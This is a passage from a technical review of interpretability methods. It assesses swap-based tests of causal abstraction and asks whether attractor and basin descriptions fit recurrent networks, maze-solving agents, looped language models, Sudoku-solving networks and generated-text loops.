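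Distributed alignment search (DAS) also tended to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its he-or-she successes depended mainly on them. On the is-or-are task, the share ranged from 0.2 to 76 per cent. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural downstream activity cut the share on the he-or-she task from nearly all successes to under 5 per cent. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty did not help. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining he-or-she successes still came through visible pathways.

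Planting pathways in a model shows which ones a detector can find, but doesn't measure how common they are in unmodified models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring only about pathways that take neurons out of range, because the same test detected at most 2.6 per cent of the successes that used the wrong mechanism while keeping neurons in range.

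### Displacements that fade

The dynamics of a recurrent network with attractors can remove a displacement, which helps here. This argument follows from the definitions of fibres and basins, although it does not appear in any of these studies.

Let h* be a natural state that holds the intended value, and suppose the swap inserts h* + δ. In a linear network with a line attractor and no input, the displacement δ evolves by the same rule as the state, so all of it fades except (ℓ·δ)r. If ℓ·δ = 0, the two states lie on the same fibre and the displacement shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the stored value stays off by ℓ·δ.

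The same holds in nonlinear networks. States on the same fibre approach each other, and states in the same basin approach the same attractor. If that attractor is a fixed point, the displacement between the states disappears. If it is a loop, the two states may stay at different points on it, but the label is still right. A displacement that crosses to another fibre or basin changes the variable.

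Whether a displacement crosses a basin boundary matters much more than its size. In the one-unit flip-flop, the state 5 is far beyond anything the unit can reach, but it moves to 1.00 and then 0.96, like any positive state. A tiny push across 0, however, reverses the label. So distance from natural states can be a poor guide to harm.

Once the displacement has faded, any hidden pathway it activated becomes inactive. This includes in-range pathways, because the whole state now matches a natural one, so no combination of units can be unusual. Researchers can check this by comparing the swapped run, some steps later, with a natural run that holds the same value. They cannot wait for the displacement to fade in Liu and Chen's language models, which produce the answer a fixed number of layers after the intervention.

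Outputs are still unreliable until the state settles. Take the two-unit network in which y halves at every step and x gains what y loses, and suppose that y never exceeds 1 in ordinary runs. Let the output be

x + 3·max(0, y − 1)

The second term is a hidden pathway. The base run rests at (2, 0) and the source at (5, 0). An orthogonal swap along ℓ moves the base to (3.5, 1.5), where the output is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. The high-level model also predicts 5, but the pathway supplied 1.5 of it. One step later the state is (4.25, 0.75), the pathway contributes nothing and the output is 4.25. The output then climbs back to 5, this time because of the stored value.

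A pathway can also alter what the network stores. Suppose max(0, y − 1) feeds into x at each step instead of into the output. Without the pathway, a swap that lands on (3, 1.5) would leave the network storing 4.5, but the pathway adds ½ and the network settles at 5. If 5 was the intended value, later outputs are good evidence about how the network uses a stored 5, but they don't show that the swap used the right direction, because the pathway corrected the swap's error.

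The necessary wait depends on the slowest fading direction. If its eigenvalue is λ, a displacement along it of size |δ| falls below a tolerance ε after about

ln(|δ|/ε) / ln(1/|λ|)

steps. The state (3.5, 1.5) is 2.12 from (5, 0), so with λ = ½ it takes eight steps to come within 0.01. If input arrives sooner, a temporary displacement can have a lasting effect, as it did with half pulses in the flip-flop. A network that receives input at every step may never have eight quiet steps, and the abstraction then has to hold for unsettled states as well.

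### Failures that swaps miss

A swap test can also miss errors in the high-level model itself. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared over thirty measures of whether a high-level explanation is valid. They used ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and a microprocessor. They also built six pairs of correct and faulty explanations to test for particular errors:

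| Error | Low-level system | Faulty explanation | Did IIA detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An unmapped resource changes the prey population | Leaves out the resource | No |
| Backup path | y = m OR (a XOR b), with a and b unmapped | y = m | No |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | No |
| False intermediate cause | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Yes |
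| Unreachable value | Output turns on when m passes 1.5, but m is only ever 0 or 2 | Turns on at m = 1 | Yes |
| Missing cause | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | No |

An explanation with a wrong intermediate value can still pass a swap test if a second error cancels the first. Suppose the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 3. Swapping m gives m = 6 and z = 9 in the system, and m = 9 and z = 9 in the faulty explanation. IIA compares only outputs, so it does not detect the difference in m. Setting m to 6 in both exposes the error, because the explanation then predicts z = 7 while the system gives z = 9.

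The last miss is harder to explain. Swapping m changes y in the system but not in the faulty explanation, so IIA should in principle detect the fault. The miss may therefore reflect how the researchers implemented IIA rather than a limit of swaps in general.

Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), the only kind of measure that detected all six errors. In one version, a researcher draws random values for some high-level variables and picks low-level states that τ maps to those values. With L for the system and H for the explanation, the error is the average of

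d(outcome of H, τ(outcome of L))

over many such interventions, where d measures how much the two outcomes differ. Some interventions also overwrite the unmapped variables with noise. The explanation treats these variables as irrelevant, so any effect on the outcome adds to the error. Without this last test, the CAE missed the hidden influence and the backup path.

Every unit may be mapped to a basin label, but τ still ignores where a state lies within its basin. The earlier check that different states with the same label behave alike is therefore the equivalent of adding noise to unmapped variables. For a line attractor, the researcher would move the state along its fibre.

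About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the errors in the benchmark. Rarer errors require proportionally more. If a label gives the wrong prediction for 1 per cent of inserted states, a researcher needs about 300 swaps for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

The CAE doesn't rule out overly flexible maps. It takes τ as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass. The CAE therefore works best with a map that comes from the flow.

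### From voltages to logic gates

One of the ten systems, a transistor-level simulation of a half-adder (a circuit that adds two bits), has continuous states and a categorical explanation. The low-level variables are voltages, and the high-level variables are the input bits a and b, their sum (a XOR b) and the carry (a AND b). The map τ labels voltages between −0.5 and 0.5 volts as 0 and voltages between 4.5 and 5.5 volts as 1. Other voltages have no label.

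These ranges resemble the cores around the attractors of a flip-flop. An input of 0.4 volts must give the same output labels as an input of 0.1 volts, and the wide gap between the ranges keeps small errors from changing a label. The CAE detected both faults the researchers introduced. One replaced XOR with OR, which gives the wrong sum only when both inputs are 1. The other added noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 volts, enough to push a reading of 0 volts out of its range about three times in four.

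The case has two limits as a model for basin labels. The researchers treated the circuit's internal voltages as part of the mechanism rather than as unmapped variables, so the test of unmapped variables had nothing to perturb. A half-adder also has no memory, because its inputs determine where every voltage settles. A closer test would use a latch, a pair of gates that feed each other. A latch has two stable states under the same input, and the bit it stores is a basin label.

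## Attractor variables in navigation agents and language models

Researchers have also described maze-solving agents and large language models in terms of attractors and basins. Three questions help to decide how literally to take these descriptions:

- Does the system apply one map repeatedly? If not, it has no flow and therefore no basins.
- Has anyone measured convergence, by showing that different starting states approach the same attractor?
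- Has anyone swapped the proposed variable between two runs and checked the result?

Repetition and convergence establish that there is an attractor. The swap tests whether the system uses it as a variable.

### Agents that remember a maze

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with recurrent networks to find a goal in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. It makes several attempts at each maze and keeps its hidden state between attempts, so it can remember what it has found. The researchers also trained agents on video games.

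Once an agent had learned a route, its hidden state followed the same closed loop on later attempts and returned to it after a disturbance. Small differences between two runs shrank in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. These results are good evidence of an attractor, although the map being iterated includes both the network and the maze, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

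Similar routes also had loops that lay close together. In three of the settings, distances between routes correlated with distances between loops at 0.75 to 0.95. A remembered route therefore resembles a position in a continuous space more than a categorical label.

To test whether the agent uses this memory, the researchers took a hidden state from an agent that had settled on a good route and inserted it at the start of an episode. They had already identified the directions of the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the route. They then randomised either these directions or all the others:

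| Hidden state at the start | Typical search time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 250 steps |
| Complete settled state | 50 steps |
| Route directions kept, the rest randomised | 50 steps |
| Route directions randomised, the rest kept | 250 steps |

The agent still found the goal quickly when most of its state was random. This suggests that the route directions carry the memory, and that randomising doesn't simply create unnatural states the network can't use.

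The agent had no competing route in memory, so this was not a swap between two tasks. A swap could use two mazes with the same walls but different goals. If the researchers inserted the memory of the first goal into a run in the second maze, the agent should walk to the first goal before searching elsewhere.

### Language models that reuse their layers

A looped language model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each pass is one step of the flow, and the prompt is a constant input.

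Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped models on 256 maths problems. They compared each model's state after each pass with its state after 128 passes. The state settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama adapted for looping, but kept drifting in Ouro.

In the models that settled, the state approached a different fixed point after each layer, so it traced a cycle within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers, the first computing ½h + 1 and the second computing ½h. The state settles at ⅔ before the first layer and 4/3 after it, so it alternates between two values from layer to layer but appears as a fixed point when sampled once per pass.

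Without a system prompt, only about 0.02 per cent of tokens in Huginn failed to reach a fixed point, though this figure depends on the detection settings.

Later work supports these findings. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that the states of Huginn and four sizes of Parcae changed less with each pass, though the largest Parcae model settled more slowly. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) finds that perturbations shrink in Huginn but not in the other four configurations it compares.

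*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects convergence to performance. A looped model normally stores separate attention data for every pass over the earlier tokens. Keeping only the data from the last pass barely changes Huginn's accuracy on maths problems but causes Ouro's to collapse. This makes sense if Huginn's earlier passes serve only to reach the fixed point.

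### One basin per prompt, or one per answer?

A model can reach different fixed points for different answers even if each prompt has only one basin. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that the model shows the same long-run behaviour for a given prompt whatever its starting state. Each prompt therefore appears to have its own attractor, so the basin label has only one value for that prompt.

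Huginn adds a representation of the prompt to its state at every pass. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the prompt asks for the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" is readable after two or three passes and remains readable through all 16, because the model regenerates it from the prompt at each pass.

If a researcher swaps in the state from a prompt about France, Huginn should return to "Tokyo" if enough passes remain, though a swap just before the output might change the answer. Such swaps would also test whether there is only one basin more sharply than random starting states, which could miss a small basin around another answer.

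If the model instead receives the prompt only once, the map is the same for all prompts of a given length, so lasting differences between answers would require different attractors. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that almost all networks of this kind have only isolated fixed points. Ouro receives its prompt only once, but it can't serve as an example because it doesn't settle.

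The clearest case of several basins for one input is the hierarchical reasoning model, a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that some puzzles had one attracting point that gave the correct solution and another that gave a wrong one. States that started closer to the correct point reached it in one or two steps, while those that started closer to the wrong point stayed near it for many steps, sometimes permanently.

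Here the basin label does distinguish answers to the same puzzle. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states with wrong answers "spurious fixed points". However, some of Ren and Liu's runs eventually left the wrong point without an outside push, so in those runs the point can't have been an attractor in the strict sense.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. They trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the network had separate basins, most of them for wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers turned into saddles and runs began to converge to the correct solution. The saddles still slowed runs that passed near them.

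They also examined four other designs, including Parcae, on Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. On hard puzzles, a tiny change to the starting state could greatly change how long the network took to converge. The fractal regions in their maps therefore show convergence time, not which answer a run reaches. If every run reaches the same answer, these regions don't make the final basin label unreliable. The regions do matter if the network has to answer after a fixed number of passes, because a run may still be near a saddle that represents a nearly correct solution.

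These results suggest that in well-trained looped models, the resting state is usually a function of the input rather than a memory held by one of several basins. Separate basins for different answers are more typical of a network that has not fully learned its task.

### Swaps without a measured attractor

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) carried out swaps in small looped transformers. Each model starts with one entity and follows a list of relations, such as from a person to an employer and then to a city. They trained the models on lists of up to 11 relations and tested them on longer ones.

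In one design, the model keeps the current entity at the position where it will give its answer. When the researchers replaced the state at that position in a base run with the state from a source run, the model usually applied the base run's next relation to the source run's entity. As in the addition example, the predicted result does not have to appear in either original run.

In another design, the entity moves along the list as the model works. The researchers swapped the state at the fifth position in 64 problems with 14 relations. The next entity matched the prediction in 90.6 per cent of cases, and the final answer did in 73.4 per cent. But the source run had the same relations as the base run, so the predicted answer was also the source's own answer. The test therefore can't show whether the swap transferred the entity or other information about the source.

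The entity alone is also not a step-consistent summary in the first design, because the model marks whether it has already used a relation. When the researchers replaced an unused relation's state with its later, used state, accuracy on that step fell to 9.4 per cent. Adding the average difference between unused and used states restored it to 93.8 per cent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The high-level model therefore needs variables for whether each relation has been used, as well as for the entity.

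These experiments did not establish that the stored entity is an attractor. Liang and colleagues found that the models rarely corrected their own errors, which then accumulated over long lists. If each entity had a robust basin, we would expect small errors to disappear.

### Why a stack of layers is not a flow

An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. The state after layer 10 passes to layer 11, which computes a different function, so it makes no sense to ask where the state would end up if layer 10 were applied repeatedly.

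Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found a pattern that resembles convergence. In Llama 3.1, prompts about the same fictional world had similar internal states at layer 24, even when they shared few words. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers pull each concept towards its own attractor.

But states can move closer together without approaching a resting state. When the two-layer example runs only once, states that start at 0 and 8 end at 0.5 and 2.5. The distance between them falls from 8 to 2, but neither state is at rest under either layer.

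Chytas and Singh model a transformer's layers by fitting one map for each concept and applying it repeatedly. The fitted map contracts, so it has an attractor, but this is a property of the approximation and not of the transformer. Because each concept has its own map, someone has to know the concept before choosing the map, whereas a basin label requires a single map with several attractors.

In a test of selective forgetting, Chytas and Singh averaged the states for each author and blocked responses that came too close to an average. They detected over 90 per cent of the questions they wanted to block while largely preserving the model's general performance. This supports using the clusters to detect concepts, whether or not they are attractors.

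### Generated text as a loop

Text generation applies the same map repeatedly. The model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again. However, the choice is usually random, and the text gets longer at every step, so the complete state can't return to an earlier value. Only a summary of the state, such as the topic of the recent text, can settle.

Limiting how much text the model sees keeps the state from growing, but the loop is still random. If every token has some chance of appearing, the loop can eventually leave any region, so a committor probability would describe it better than a basin label.

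Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, proposes that true and false answers have separate basins. Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two true and two false answers. Akarlar then replaced one layer's activity in one run with activity from another run of the same prompt.

Inserting activity from a false run into a correct one made the answer false in up to 87.5 per cent of trials. The reverse swap corrected a false answer in at most 33.3 per cent of trials, compared with 10.4 per cent when the model tried again without a swap. Akarlar concludes that the basin of false answers is easy to enter and hard to leave.

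The difference may have a simpler explanation. If a fresh attempt is correct only 10.4 per cent of the time, anything that disrupts a correct run may send the model back to its usual false answer. The controls don't rule this out because they all started from false runs. Ruling it out would require a control that inserts unrelated activity into correct runs.

Akarlar also reports that correcting an answer requires repeated intervention, because the success rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5 per cent with one swap to 33.3 per cent with four. But another test of the same single swap gave 29.2 per cent, and each condition had only 24 trials, so the evidence for an effect of repetition is weak. The study shows that internal activity affects the answer, but it infers the basins from the difference between the two directions rather than measuring them.

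*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) studied a longer loop, in which a model received its own output for 30 steps. Kaplanski injected text partway through and grouped similar results into clusters. In the main experiment, the model's input was the last 12,000 characters of a growing transcript.

About 40 tokens of injected text were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from a matched run without the injection. But two runs without injection ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. The largest increase above this baseline was about 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

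Lasting changes were less common. With 400 tokens, about 36 per cent of runs left their original cluster after the injection and ended outside it. With the whole transcript in the model's context, this share rose to about 50 per cent, and to between 75 and 80 per cent with 1,500 tokens.

The comparison with basins is less convincing because keeping the transcript matters. A flip-flop stays switched after its pulse ends, but in the full-transcript experiment the injected text remains visible, so it acts more like a constant input that changes the flow. The clusters also depend on how the researcher groups the text, and Kolen raised the same objection to extracted states.

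Kaplanski also tested loops that keep only the latest output. Nearly all of them switched when the injected text replaced that output, but this is equivalent to copying the whole state from another run. When the model received the injected text but that text did not become the next state, only 12 to 32 per cent switched.

### Measured attractors, measured swaps and analogies

| System | Best description | Main gap in the evidence |
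|---|---|---|
| Maze agents | Measured attractor | No swap between two remembered routes |
| Huginn, Parcae and looped Llama | Measured attractor, apparently one per prompt in Huginn | No swap of a settled state |
| Sudoku network | Measured attractors, several for some puzzles | No swap of part of a solution |
| Small looped transformers | Measured swap | No evidence that the stored entity is an attractor |
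| True and false answers | Measured swap of internal activity | No measured basins |
| Recursive text loops | Analogy | Clusters depend on the researcher's grouping |
| Concept clusters | Analogy | No repeated map |

The Sudoku network is the best candidate for a full test of basin labels because it can have several attractors under the same input. A puzzle with two separate places where a pair of digits can be exchanged would have four solutions and could serve as the test. If the network has a basin for each solution, a swap should be able to change the digits in one place and leave the other unchanged. The network's training puzzles each had only one solution, so it might first need training on puzzles with several.
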